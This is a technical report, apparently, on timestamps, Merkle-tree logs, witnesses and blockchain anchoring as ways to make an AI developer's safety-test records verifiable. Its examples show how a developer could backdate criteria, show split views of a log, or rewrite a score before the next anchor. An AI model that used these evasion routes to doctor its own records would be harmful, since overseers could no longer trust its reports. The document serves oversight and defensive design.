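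The timestamping service that Haber and Stornetta designed in 1991 links clients' certificates together, which makes it difficult for even a dishonest service to issue false dates. The service cannot postdate a document, because the certificate would have to contain data from requests that have not arrived. It cannot backdate one either, because the next client in the sequence already holds a certificate linked to a different request. A certificate dates a document only to the interval between the neighbouring requests, so the method needs a service that receives requests frequently.

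Their second scheme needs no central service. The document's hash seeds a random-number generator that selects *k* clients, and each client signs the hash and the current time. To get a false timestamp, a cheat needs a document whose hash selects only dishonest clients. If a fraction ε of the clients are dishonest, finding such a document takes about (1/ε)^*k* attempts. With half of the clients dishonest and 80 signers, that is 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, attempts.

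Bayer and colleagues let a timestamping service publish one value for many documents. The service joins two clients' hashes and hashes the result, joins that with the result from another pair and hashes again, and continues until a single value remains, called the *root*. This structure is a *Merkle tree*. Each client keeps its document and the hashes needed to recompute the root from it. With a million documents, each client needs 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. The service then prints the root in a newspaper, so a forger would have to alter copies in libraries all over the world.

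Surety has used these ideas since 1995, according to the research blog post *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020). Surety's *Our Technology* describes how the company prints a weekly summary hash in The New York Times. Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* says that anyone with a certificate can check it against the printed value without the company's help. A verifier who trusts only the newspaper may be able to confirm only that a record existed by a date almost a week after it was submitted.

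These timestamps fail if somebody learns to find two files with the same hash. Haber and Stornetta note that this would make every earlier timestamp doubtful, whereas a payment system could still accept its old payments as valid. The remedy is to stamp everything again with a stronger hash function while the old one is still sound. Their 1991 paper proposed stamping only the old certificate again. Bayer and colleagues showed that this was a mistake, because once a forger can find a second document with the same hash, the old certificate fits both documents. The client therefore has to stamp the document and the certificate together.

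Haber and Stornetta also recommended that businesses list the hashes of each day's documents and have the list timestamped every evening. A company does not yet know which documents will later incriminate it, and by the time it finds out, it can no longer change them unnoticed. This works well for test logs and approvals but less well for a safety limit, because the developer knows in advance that the limit will matter and can timestamp several versions and later present whichever suits it.

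### Timestamp authorities

Most timestamps today come from a company that the verifier has to trust. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001), which engineers usually call RFC 3161, defines the procedure. The developer sends a hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a *token*. The developer can include a random number in the request, and the authority must repeat it in the token, so nobody can pass off an old token as a new one. The token can also include an accuracy. A token for 14:00:00 with an accuracy of one second means that the authority issued it between 13:59:59 and 14:00:01. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets one second as the baseline, and several authorities issue such tokens for free.

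The main weakness is the authority's signing key. Anyone who steals the key can sign a token with any date, and so can the authority if it colludes with the developer. According to Adams, once the key is stolen, a verifier can no longer trust any token signed with it, including honest ones issued years earlier. The authority's list of issued tokens may help distinguish genuine tokens from false ones. Adams also suggests getting a second token from a different authority, which costs the developer almost nothing and means that a cheat would have to compromise both authorities.

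EU law recognises a stricter kind, the *qualified* timestamp. *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014*, known as eIDAS, requires a time source linked to Coordinated Universal Time, a signature or seal from the provider, and a binding between date and data that reasonably rules out undetected changes. EU courts must presume that the date on a qualified timestamp is accurate and the data unaltered, so an opponent has to prove otherwise. Courts cannot reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is not qualified, but it carries no such presumption.

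*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) sets out the technical standards for qualified timestamps. A provider that follows them keeps its signing key in a certified device, scans its network for weaknesses every quarter, commissions a penetration test every year and marks its tokens as qualified. Providers can show compliance in other ways, but then they are not automatically presumed to comply. Providers usually charge less than a euro per timestamp. For a developer that expects a dispute in a European court, this is probably the best value of the methods here, although the legal presumption attached to a qualified timestamp does not cover whether the document is true or is the only version.

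Timestamps also don't stop an operator from changing log entries before they are stamped. In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) describes a system under construction that checks and logs the actions of AI agents, with qualified timestamps planned for batches of log entries. Racioppi concedes that a dishonest operator could suppress entries before the next timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals or a second signer. Stamping hourly instead of daily would cut the time available to rewrite the newest entries from up to a day to up to an hour.

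### Anchoring in Bitcoin

*Anchoring* means placing a hash in a public ledger that the operator cannot rewrite. Bitcoin's ledger, for example, grows by one block of transactions about every ten minutes. Computers called miners compete to add each block through a long search for a number that gives the block a hash of a rare form. Each block contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an old block would require repeating the search for that block and every later one. As a result, no single company, even the one that placed a hash there, can backdate it.

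OpenTimestamps is free software for proving when a record existed. Its developer, Peter Todd, explains in his announcement that the program sends a hash of the record to several "calendar" servers, which combine many users' hashes into one Bitcoin transaction. The Bitcoin network takes a few hours to confirm the timestamp. Until then, the AI developer has to rely on the servers to complete it, and should save the finished proof as soon as possible in case the servers disappear. The proof is a list of hashes linking the record to a Bitcoin block, and anyone with a copy of the blockchain can check it.

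Miners set the timestamp on each block. Bitcoin's rules let it run up to two hours ahead of real time, and in practice it can also lag by about an hour, so a cautious verifier allows two hours either way. Brömme adds that fees and network delays may affect the order of two hashes on a blockchain, so it need not match the order of the events.

Batching can also hide the order in which records were made. *Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers for Resource-Constrained Environments* (El Khatabi, 2026) describes a log for remote sensors that combines each day's records into one root and anchors it with OpenTimestamps, optionally alongside an RFC 3161 token. The software sorts the hashes before combining them, so the root is the same whatever order the records arrived in. If a developer using this design set its limit and ran its test on 10 April, it could prove that both records existed by the time of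 the anchor, but not which came first.

| Method | Precision | Whom the verifier trusts | Cost to the developer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked timestamps with a newspaper | About a week from the newspaper alone | The hash function and the newspaper's archives | A fee to the service, which pays for the notice | The client loses the hashes that lead to the printed root |
| RFC 3161 token | About a second | The authority and its key | Often free | The authority colludes or loses its key |
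| Qualified timestamp | About a second | The same, under official supervision | Usually under a euro | The same, with less likelihood |
| OpenTimestamps | Several hours | The majority of Bitcoin's computing power | Free | The servers vanish before the developer saves the full proof |

On 1 March, the developer in the example should get both a timestamp token and a Bitcoin proof for the criteria. The token gives a precise time, and if the timestamp authority later turns out to be dishonest, the Bitcoin proof still shows that the criteria existed by that evening.

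### Clocks that can catch each other out

A verifier with only one timestamp token cannot tell whether the authority's clock was right. Roughtime, a protocol that Google engineers introduced in 2016, lets a client prove that a server's clock was wrong by querying several servers in turn. The client sends a random number to server A, which returns a signed reply containing that number, the time and a margin of error. The client combines A's reply with a new random number, hashes the result and sends the hash to server B. B's signed reply contains this hash, so B must have signed after A.

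Suppose A's reply gives 12:00:00 and B's, signed later, gives 11:40:00, each with a margin of ten seconds. The two replies prove to anyone that at least one of the clocks was wrong, but not which one. A client that queries several more servers can usually find the one whose time differs from the rest, but Roughtime cannot expose servers that all give the same false time.

Roughtime is accurate to a few seconds, and its public servers are free to use. A client normally sends a random number, but a developer can send the hash of a document instead, and the reply then also timestamps the document. The protocol is particularly useful to an auditor working on the developer's premises. The developer's network can delay a reply but cannot substitute an old one, because an old reply would not contain the number the auditor has just chosen. The auditor still has to bring the servers' public keys from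 outside, along with a watch to measure the delay.

### Values that nobody could know earlier

A *randomness beacon* is a service that publishes a fresh random value at fixed intervals. The US standards agency NIST has run one that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds, but users must trust NIST not to reveal a value early. The beacon network drand spreads that trust over a group of organisations, each holding a share of a key. Enough of them must cooperate to produce the next value, so no single member can learn it in advance. A recent Bitcoin block hash also works, because nobody can know it before the block is mined. A block's timestamp may be two hours ahead of the real time, so the verifier should subtract two hours to get a safe lower bound.

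To show that a test ran after a certain time, the beacon value has to affect the test itself. If the developer just writes the value for 09:00 on 10 April at the top of the results file, this proves only that it wrote the file after that time. An employee could have copied February's scores underneath. On 1 March, the developer could instead commit to a rule that uses this beacon value to choose 100 tasks from a pool of 1,000 and to set the *seeds*, the numbers that determine the random choices a model makes as it writes an answer.

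The developer could still run all 1,000 tasks in February and later pick out the answers to the 100 that the beacon selected, but it would have used the wrong seeds. A verifier able to rerun a few of those tasks on the same model with the right seeds would get different answers, provided that the software always gives the same answer for the same seed. Large models running on many processors often don't, which weakens the check. Even perfect proof of the earliest time the official run could have happened does not rule out an earlier rehearsal.

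### WoSign's certificates

A lower time bound can also expose a false date. A certificate authority is a company that vouches for the identity of websites by signing certificates, which browsers check. The authority writes the start date on each certificate. Industry rules banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing hash function, from 1 January 2016, and browser makers planned to enforce the ban by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with later start dates. An authority could keep selling them after the ban by writing a start date in December 2015.

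Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, described what happened next in a notice to its security-policy mailing list, *Incidents involving the CA WoSign* (2016). In July 2016, it became clear that anyone who changed one parameter in a request to an automated service run by StartCom, another authority, received a SHA-1 certificate dated 20 December 2015. The signature was valid, but the person making the request knew that the certificate was months newer than its date because it contained a public key they had just supplied.

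WoSign, the Chinese certificate authority that had written the code, denied backdating certificates to avoid the browsers' restrictions. It said 20 December was the day it had stopped using the code. Mozilla did not accept this and concluded in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) that WoSign had backdated certificates to get around the deadline and had also failed to disclose that it had bought StartCom.

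Mozilla's penalty shows the problem with relying on dates written by the suspect. Firefox would reject certificates from the two companies dated after 21 October 2016, but the companies could evade this by backdating new certificates. Mozilla therefore warned that if it discovered, by any means, any further backdating, it would permanently stop trusting all of their certificates.

### Proving that time has passed

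A *verifiable delay function* is a calculation that takes a long time to do and very little time to check. Dan Boneh, Joseph Bonneau and colleagues (2018) defined the idea in *Verifiable Delay Functions*. The calculation consists of steps that a computer has to perform one after another, so extra processors do not help. A common version starts with a number *x* and squares it *T* times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *N*:

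*y* = *x*^(2^*T*) mod *N*.

Each squaring needs the result of the one before. Anyone who knew the prime factors of *N* could take a shortcut, so the system has to generate *N* without anyone learning them. A short proof accompanies *y*, and a verifier can check it in far less time than the calculation took.

If the fastest known machine performs 100 million squarings per second, a calculation of 8.64 × 10¹² squarings takes it 24 hours. A developer who secretly owns a machine twice as fast needs only 12 hours, so the guarantee depends on an estimate of how fast the best existing hardware is.

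The result *y* doesn't show when it was computed, so the developer could have calculated it last year. But if *x* is the beacon value for 09:00 on 10 April and the delay is one day, *y* could not have existed before about 09:00 on 11 April. A delay function can therefore push back the earliest possible time for *y* by a known amount, but it needs the beacon to supply the date. Delay functions also help build a beacon from public data such as share prices. A trader might try to influence the random value with a last-minute trade, but would not learn the trade's effect until it was too late to make another.

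### The running example as two intervals

The table shows what a verifier could conclude about the developer's claim from different evidence. Where it mentions a beacon, the value published at 09:00 on 10 April determined the tasks and seeds, and the verifier has confirmed this by rerunning some of the tasks.

| Evidence for the criteria | Evidence for the test | Latest time for the criteria | Earliest time for the test | Is the order proved? |
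|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token, 1 March, 14:00:00, accurate to 1 second | Beacon | 1 March, 14:00:01 | 10 April, 09:00 | Yes, with almost 40 days to spare |
| The same token | Only a token on the score, 10 April, 17:30 | 1 March, 14:00:01 | None | No |
| Sent to a linked timestamping service on 8 April, root printed on 12 April | Beacon | 12 April | 10 April, 09:00 | No, the intervals overlap by about two days |
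| Bitcoin block marked 10 April, 08:30 | Beacon | 10 April, 10:30, allowing two hours | 10 April, 09:00 | No, the intervals overlap by 90 minutes |
| Token, 10 April, 08:59:00, accurate to 1 second | Beacon | 10 April, 08:59:01 | 10 April, 09:00 | Yes, with 59 seconds to spare |

A token for the criteria and another for the score do not prove that the developer set the criteria before running the test. The developer could have run the test in February, chosen the limit on 1 March and had the score stamped in April, and it would hold the same two genuine tokens, 40 days apart. A hurried auditor would probably still find a developer with these tokens the most convincing, because the dates match its account. With both a beacon value and a token on the score, the verifier can place the test between 09:00 and 17:30 on 10 April.

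An overlap can occur even when the developer is honest. The developer that used the newspaper sent its criteria two days before the test, but the printed root came out too late to prove it. That developer may still persuade a verifier who trusts the timestamping service's own record of 8 April. The developer that got its token at 08:59 has proved that its criteria came before the test, but it has no evidence that it wrote them on 1 March, as it said in public.

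Adams's rule normally lets a verifier order two tokens only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies. Tokens for 09:00:00 and 09:00:01.5, each accurate to one second, may have been issued in either order, since their times differ by 1.5 seconds and their accuracies add up to 2 seconds.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Sometimes a developer has to prove how much time passed between two events, as well as their order. For example, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic is adopting the wait as an experiment, a first step towards preventing AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. Amodei also proposes a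 legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's pledge to wait 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a forecast from the AI Futures Project, a research group. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. An effect this small could easily be lost if the company counted the 14 days from a date a week too early.

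Let *E* be the end of training and *F* the first use of the model in capabilities research. Since neither time is known exactly, Anthropic would have to show that

*L*(*F*) − *U*(*E*) ≥ 14 days.

The company can easily get an upper bound on *E*. Suppose it has the hash of the finished model's weights stamped at noon on 10 January, and its first research job depends on a beacon value from noon on 25 January. The gap is 15 days, which is enough. Precision matters more here than in the running example. If the company relied on a hash printed in a weekly newspaper, it might have to wait 21 days to prove a gap of 14.

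A verifier would also have to check that the model used on 25 January has the hash timestamped on 10 January. Otherwise Anthropic could timestamp an unfinished version and train it for ten more days during the waiting period. Any later adjustment to the weights changes the hash, so the company would need to say beforehand which adjustments restart the wait. It would also need a rule for versions saved during training, which may be almost as capable as the finished model. The pledge counts from the end of training, so a literal reading would let the company use these versions up to the last day of training.

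The lower bound on *F* is much harder to prove. The beacon value proves that the job Anthropic presents as the first one began no earlier than 25 January, but it cannot rule out an earlier job on 12 January, because timestamps cannot show that something did not happen. A delay function would not help, because it would prove only that some machine had been calculating for two weeks. The company could start one from the hash of the weights and run it while the model did research on another machine.

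Somebody therefore has to watch, and METR is an obvious candidate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. On the day training ends, METR could hash the weights itself, so that the start of the wait would not depend on Anthropic's clock. During the next two weeks, it could examine who had access to the model and what they asked it to do.

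METR would still see mostly what Anthropic's own systems recorded. A stronger arrangement would keep the model off the research machines until an outsider released a key on the fifteenth day. But Anthropic needs to run the model during those two weeks to test its safety, and much of that work looks to an outsider like capabilities research. Testing how well a model writes training software, for instance, serves both purposes. Anthropic would have to define the difference before the wait began, and METR would have to read the jobs to apply that definition.

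## Keeping one order of events and one version of the log

Between 1 March and 1 May, the developer in the example records a limit and a score, along with abandoned runs, changes to the grading rules, reviews and approvals. A verifier often needs to know which of two entries came first. If the developer timestamped each record separately, it could hand over only the helpful ones. Keeping all the records in one log lets outsiders hold a single hash that fixes every entry and its position. They also need a way to check that the log they see in May is the March log with new entries added only at the end.

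A hash chain allows both checks, but they are slow because the verifier has to process every entry between the one in question and the newest. Crosby and Wallach estimated that proving a randomly chosen entry was in a chain of 80 million might take 800 MB of data. Their *history tree*, a Merkle tree adapted to logs that keep growing, needed 3 KB for the same proof.

### Eight entries and one root

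Suppose the developer's log has eight entries by 1 May.

| Entry | Date | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 February | Build 7 of the model entered for testing |
| 2 | 1 March | Limit: 20% |
| 3 | 10 April, 09:00 | Test starts on build 7 |
| 4 | 10 April, 17:00 | Score: 17% |
| 5 | 28 April | Review: under the limit, release |
| 6 | 29 April | Safeguards switched on |
| 7 | 30 April | Named executive approves the release |
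| 8 | 1 May | Result published |

The logging program combines the hashes of these entries in a Merkle tree.

```
                     root
                /            \
          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
      h12       h34        h56       h78
     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h1 is the hash of entry one, h12 is *H*(h1 ‖ h2), h1234 is *H*(h12 ‖ h34), and the root is *H*(h1234 ‖ h5678). Editing any entry changes the root, and so does swapping two entries, because *H*(h1 ‖ h2) and *H*(h2 ‖ h1) differ.

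An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log. To prove that the limit is there, the developer sends entry two and three hashes, h1, h34 and h5678. The verifier hashes the entry to get h2, combines it with h1 to get h12, combines that with h34 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678 to get the root. If this matches the root that the verifier already holds, the limit is the second entry in the log. The verifier has learned only hashes of the other entries. (An outsider could guess a short entry from its hash, so the developer should salt the entries, as it did its criteria.)

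Like the timestamping service's tree, a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes per inclusion proof, or about 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log contains every entry of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose an auditor noted the root at 09:05 on 10 April, when the log had three entries and its root was *H*(h12 ‖ h3). In May, the developer sends the auditor h3, h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor first hashes h12 with h3 and checks that the result is the old root. The auditor then hashes h3 with h4, h12 with that result, and the new result with h5678, and checks that this gives the new root. Both calculations use the same h12 and h3, so the first three entries must be the same in both logs. If the developer had changed the limit, h12 would have changed too, and no single value of h12 would produce both roots. For a million entries,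 a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

These proofs fix the order in which the developer logged its entries, which may differ from the order of the events. A developer that ran its test in February and logged it in April would pass both checks.

### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is the longest-established system of this kind, according to Transparency.dev's *And that's a wrap!* (2025), a report on a conference of people who build such logs. The system publishes the certificates that companies such as WoSign issue to websites, so that a website's owner can look for certificates they never requested. Its first specification, RFC 6962, appeared in 2013. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), published as RFC 9162, replaced that specification and describes its tree as essentially the one that Crosby and Wallach proposed.

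RFC 9162 puts one byte in front of the data before hashing it, 0 for a log entry and 1 for a pair of hashes. Without that byte, someone could pass off the string h1 ‖ h2 as a log entry, because its hash, h12, is in the tree.

The operator of a certificate log signs a promise to add each new certificate within a fixed period, and it may also give out a root as old as that period. A bad certificate can therefore be in use for twice the period before anyone can find it. If an AI developer allowed itself a day to add entries under the same rules, outsiders might wait two days to see a new one.

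Laurie and colleagues concede that a log operator can defeat all of these checks by showing different versions of the log to different people, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. That may be acceptable when one company issues the certificates and another runs the log. In the example, the developer both writes the entries and runs the log, so the log is not a third party.

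### Two logs that both pass

Inclusion and consistency proofs do not prevent a *split view*, in which the developer shows its risk committee a log with a 15% limit and the auditor one with a 20% limit. If the developer starts both logs on 1 March and only ever adds entries to them, every proof for each log is valid.

A system described as providing "non-equivocation" does not always prevent a developer from presenting two different logs. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) uses the term for a proof that nobody can feasibly find two different sequences of records whose hash chains end in the same value. The developer's two logs satisfy this definition because their hash chains end in different values.

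However, a split view is hard to maintain. No consistency proof can connect the two logs after they diverge, so the developer must always show each person the version they have already seen. If a committee member and the auditor ever compare roots for the same number of entries, they will have two different roots signed by the developer, which is proof of cheating.

People who hold roots can check for such conflicts by sharing their roots with one another, a practice called *gossip*. In Crosby and Wallach's design, whoever adds an entry must immediately send the resulting root to the auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. RFC 9162 mentions gossip but doesn't define a method. An auditor on the developer's premises may have difficulty gossiping, because the developer can block messages on its own network and a confidentiality agreement may forbid the auditor from sharing the root it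 received.

### Witnesses

It is more reliable to have outsiders, called *witnesses*, compare roots before anyone relies on them. Sigsum, a project that runs public logs of software signatures, calls this a gossip protocol built into the log. The developer sends each new root to every witness, along with a consistency proof from the last root that witness signed. The witness checks the proof, signs the new root together with the current time, and stores that root in place of the old one. Verifiers accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed.

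Adding witnesses to a log takes little work. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes adding them to a small public service that looks up people's encryption keys. The change took 43 lines of code and delayed each new root by less than a second. A witness needs to store only one root per log and never receives the entries, so the developer can keep them confidential.

A witness also cannot tell whether a log's entries are true, so it would sign the root of a log that named the wrong model. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* says that witnesses "are not concerned with the contents of the log's leaves", and other people have to check the entries.

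The auditor can also use the time in a witness's signature to detect an outdated root. Without this check, the developer could give the auditor a genuine root from 10 April in May, signed by every witness, and conceal all later entries. Valsorda's original program had this weakness, which was fixed by adding about 15 lines to check the age of the witnesses' signatures.

### How many signatures to require

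One honest witness is enough to show that the developer has not rewritten the log that witness sees. But the developer could send the 15% log to one witness and the 20% log to another, so verifiers need signatures from several witnesses to prevent these split views. How many they need depends on how many witnesses might help the developer cheat.

Let there be *n* witnesses, of which *f* are dishonest, and suppose that a verifier requires *k* signatures on a root. Any two groups of *k* witnesses must have at least 2*k* − *n* members in common, because together they have 2*k* places to fill and only *n* different witnesses to fill them. If two conflicting roots each have *k* signatures, every witness in the overlap has signed both. An honest witness never does that, so all of them must be dishonest. Two conflicting roots are therefore impossible if

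2*k* − *n* > *f*.

In *Byzantine quorum systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1998) studied the more general problem of relying on a group of servers when some may behave arbitrarily.

Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign, so an honest developer can be sure of getting its roots accepted only if *k* is at most *n* − *f*, the number of honest witnesses. Both conditions can hold only if *n* is greater than 3*f*. If two witnesses are dishonest, there must be at least seven in total, and with exactly seven, *k* must be 5.

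| Signatures required from seven witnesses | Can two dishonest witnesses get conflicting roots accepted? | Can they block an honest developer? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes. Two honest witnesses sign one root, three sign the other, and the dishonest pair signs both | No |
| 5 | No, since 2 × 5 − 7 = 3, which is more than 2 | No, the five honest witnesses are enough |
| 6 | No | Yes, only five honest witnesses remain |

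A witness may count as dishonest even if its operator has no bad intent. If the operator restores it from an old backup, the witness loses its record of the latest root it signed and may sign a conflicting one.

Verifiers who require fewer signatures need another safeguard. Valsorda describes a policy that accepts any three signatures out of ten, which makes it easy to publish a root when some witnesses are offline. But a developer could show a different log to each of three groups of three honest witnesses and get enough signatures for each version. Valsorda proposes supplying signatures from at least eight of the ten witnesses to *monitors*, programs that read the whole log. Any group of eight overlaps with any group of three in at least one witness. That witness protects the monitors only if it is honest, so they should require one more signature for each dishonest witness.

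### Counting owners

Suppose the developer runs all seven witnesses in its own cloud account, on separate machines with separate keys. If the developer is dishonest, *f* is 7. The rule then requires 2*k* − 7 > 7, so *k* would have to be at least 8, which is more than the number of witnesses. The developer's employee can make all seven machines sign both logs. A verifier therefore has to count the people or organisations who can make the witnesses sign, rather than the machines.

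Coproduct's *Split-Trust*, a guide to protecting logs of AI agents' actions, recommends spreading signers across "failure domains you control" and requiring a quorum of them to sign. This helps protect against a cloud region going offline or an intruder taking over one machine, but it doesn't restrain the owner of all the domains.

Even the witnesses for Valsorda's service are not fully independent, because Geomys, Valsorda's own organisation, runs one of them and also operates the log. Google and the VPN company Mullvad run the other two. The service requires signatures from two of the three. Two different pairs of witnesses have only one member in common (2 × 2 − 3 = 1), so the policy tolerates no dishonest witnesses. If Geomys wanted to cheat, its witness could sign two conflicting versions of the log while Google's signed one and Mullvad's the other. Google's witness is also its development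 witness, which Google says nobody should rely on for any reason.

Google's TrustFabric team has also built the ArmoredWitness, a small device with publicly available hardware and software designs. Transparency.dev reported 15 of them, held by trusted custodians. On Sigsum's mailing list in January 2025, Niels Möller considered a rule that users require signatures from eight of the 15. An attacker who controlled the log and one device could show one version to seven honest devices and a second version to the other seven, then have the compromised device sign both, giving each version eight signatures. Rasmus (2025) replied that the proposal concerned only what users require, and that monitors should follow a different policy. Requiring ten signatures would tolerate four compromised devices. But all 15 belong to one "reputational unit", TrustFabric, so a verifier who suspects Google should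 count them as one witness.

### What is available now

Public witnesses exist, but mostly as trial services. Google runs one for development and one for staging, the last step before normal operation. Both run on a best-effort basis, and Google is still preparing a production witness. IPng, an independent operator, runs testing and staging witnesses and is building a production one, according to its *Certificate Transparency*. In late 2025, Transparency.dev described the witness network as beginning to scale. The logs it lists as using early witnesses record things such as software packages and firmware, and none records AI safety tests.

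Witnesses can handle the load, since IPng has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests per second. An AI developer could ask a regulator, a university, an evaluator such as METR and a few competitors to run one witness each, which would be little work for each. The developer should name the witnesses and the number of signatures in the criteria document that it commits to on 1 March. Otherwise it could wait until May and choose the witnesses that happened to sign the more convenient log. Verifiers should get each witness's key directly from that witness.

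### Keys that the logger destroys

Witnesses protect only what the developer has already sent them. *Forward-secure* logging gives newer entries some protection, though against a different adversary. The best-known example is Schneier and Kelsey's log, which destroys each key after using it. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named the general property *forward integrity*.

Each key is the hash of the one before it, so an intruder who finds the current key cannot compute earlier keys to forge the authentication tags on earlier entries. A trusted person elsewhere keeps the first key and can compute all the others from it, so they will notice if an entry from before the break-in has changed.

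The intruder can still delete the newest entries, because the remaining entries all have correct tags. Some later schemes prevent this by combining all the tags into one running tag and erasing the individual ones, so the intruder has no valid tag for the shorter log.

Crosby and Wallach explain that forward integrity assumes the logger is honest until the break-in. A dishonest developer can keep the first key and forge any entry, and nobody can prove that it destroyed every copy. Letting the auditor choose the first key does not help if the key is then stored on a server the developer can read. The developer would need protected hardware that hides the key even from the hardware's owner.

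Forward-secure logging is still useful because a developer also needs protection from its own staff. It would expose an employee who altered the March limit on 29 April, as long as the employee had not copied the early keys and someone outside the log team held the first key.

### How often to anchor

A developer that has no witnesses can still anchor its roots by sending them to a timestamp authority or a public ledger. But until the next anchor, the developer can delete, insert or reorder any entries logged since the last one, then recompute the tree and anchor the result. Witnessed logs have the same weakness between signed roots.

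The interval between anchors hardly matters for the main claim in the example. The developer logs the limit on 1 March and starts the test on 10 April, so even daily anchors fix the limit more than five weeks before the test. The interval matters much more on the day of the test.

Suppose the model solves 22 of the 100 tasks on 10 April, and the developer logs a score of 22% at 17:00. At 17:20, staff decide that six of the solved tasks were faulty and exclude them. The score is now 16 out of 94, or 17%, and the model passes. The staff may be right about the six tasks, but an auditor would want to know that they excluded them after seeing a failing score.

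With a daily anchor at midnight, the developer has until then to hide this. It can move the exclusion to 08:50, before the test started, and delete the 22% score. With hourly anchors at half past, the 09:30 root already contains the start of the test with no exclusion before it, so the developer can't make the exclusion look like part of the original plan. But the last anchor was at 16:30, so the developer can still delete the 22% score and date the exclusion to 16:45, before there was any score. If the staff had waited until 17:40 to add the exclusion, the 17:30 root would have locked in the 22% score too.

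The table compares the two schedules. Its prices are based on the cost per anchor that Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated for Ethereum, a public blockchain, and for a cheaper network built on top of it.

| Schedule | What the developer can rewrite at 17:20 | Anchors from 1 March to 1 May | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, at midnight | The whole of 10 April | 61 | About $420 | About 14 cents |
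| Hourly, at half past | Everything since 16:30 | 1,464 | About $10,080 | About $3.36 |

Cost therefore doesn't justify anchoring only once a day, especially since some timestamp authorities are free. The developer should also anchor at important events, such as immediately before the test starts and as soon as the grading program produces a score. In the example, an anchor at 17:00 would have locked in the 22% result before the staff could discuss it.

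Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that an operator may deliberately delay an anchor, so somebody outside has to know the schedule and notice when one is late. This is easier if the developer anchors on quiet days as well. Valsorda's service publishes a fresh root every day even if nobody has added an entry.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined most of these methods in Agent Flight Recorder, which logs the actions of AI agents. Each entry describes one action in eight fields. They include what the model proposed to do, which safety rules checked it, who approved it, what actually ran and what changed as a result. The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and, in its standard setting, builds a Merkle tree over every 100 of them. It then combines each tree's root *M*ₜ with the previous anchored value:

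*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁).

Only *R*ₜ and a hash of the previous value go onto the blockchain. If the operator later removes a whole batch, the hash stored with the next value no longer matches the value before it.

Recording an action took about 48 microseconds at the median, and each entry used 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. Roughly one entry in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction. These delays are negligible compared with the time an agent usually spends running a command. At one action per second, anchoring entries in batches of 100 leaves the operator 100 seconds to rewrite them, and anchoring 100,000 actions on the cheaper network would cost about $2.30. Batches of ten reduce the window to ten seconds and raise the cost to about $23.

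Most of this evidence comes from simulated agents. The team replayed only five real coding sessions, with 38 actions in total. They measured the anchoring on a test network and then converted the results into dollars. Real agents work in bursts, so a batch of 100 actions could take a few seconds or most of an afternoon.

About 15% of the simulated actions ran at the same time as others. The recorder puts such actions in a single sequence but can mark them as concurrent, so an investigator does not assume the earlier entry caused the later one. The separate fields also make the log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search of a plain log for safety-rule checks returned 79 matches, only one relevant, while a search of the recorder's fields returned only the relevant one.

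The perfect score on the split-view test is less convincing than it looks. The team anchored one version of a log, made a second version with a separate recorder, and compared the second version's roots with the first version's anchors, which were bound to differ. A dishonest developer would anchor each version from a different blockchain account and tell the auditor about only one account. To prevent this, the operator has to announce in advance which account it will use. If two anchors from that account then have the same batch number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. Bindschaedler and colleagues present blockchain anchoring as the only method they compared that does not require the parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust. This is true of the ledger, but the parties still have to agree on the account. The comparison also leaves out logs with independent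 witnesses, and the team did not test its system against timestamp authorities.

The recorder is not designed to capture actions that bypass it. If the operator loses the log entries behind an anchor, the anchored hash proves only that a log existed. An outsider can guard against this loss by keeping encrypted copies of the entries from the start. The recorder encrypts each entry with a separate key, so the operator can let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest. All of these keys are derived from one master key, so an operator that can still open the neighbouring entries cannot plausibly claim to have lost the key to an entry it wants to hide.

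## Showing that the log is complete and describes what ran

Suppose the developer ran its hazard test four times in April, got scores of 24%, 22%, 26% and 17%, and logged only the last run. Timestamps and witnesses would not reveal the other three, because nobody can hash or sign a record that the developer never wrote. They also would not show whether the logged run used build 7 or a weaker model.

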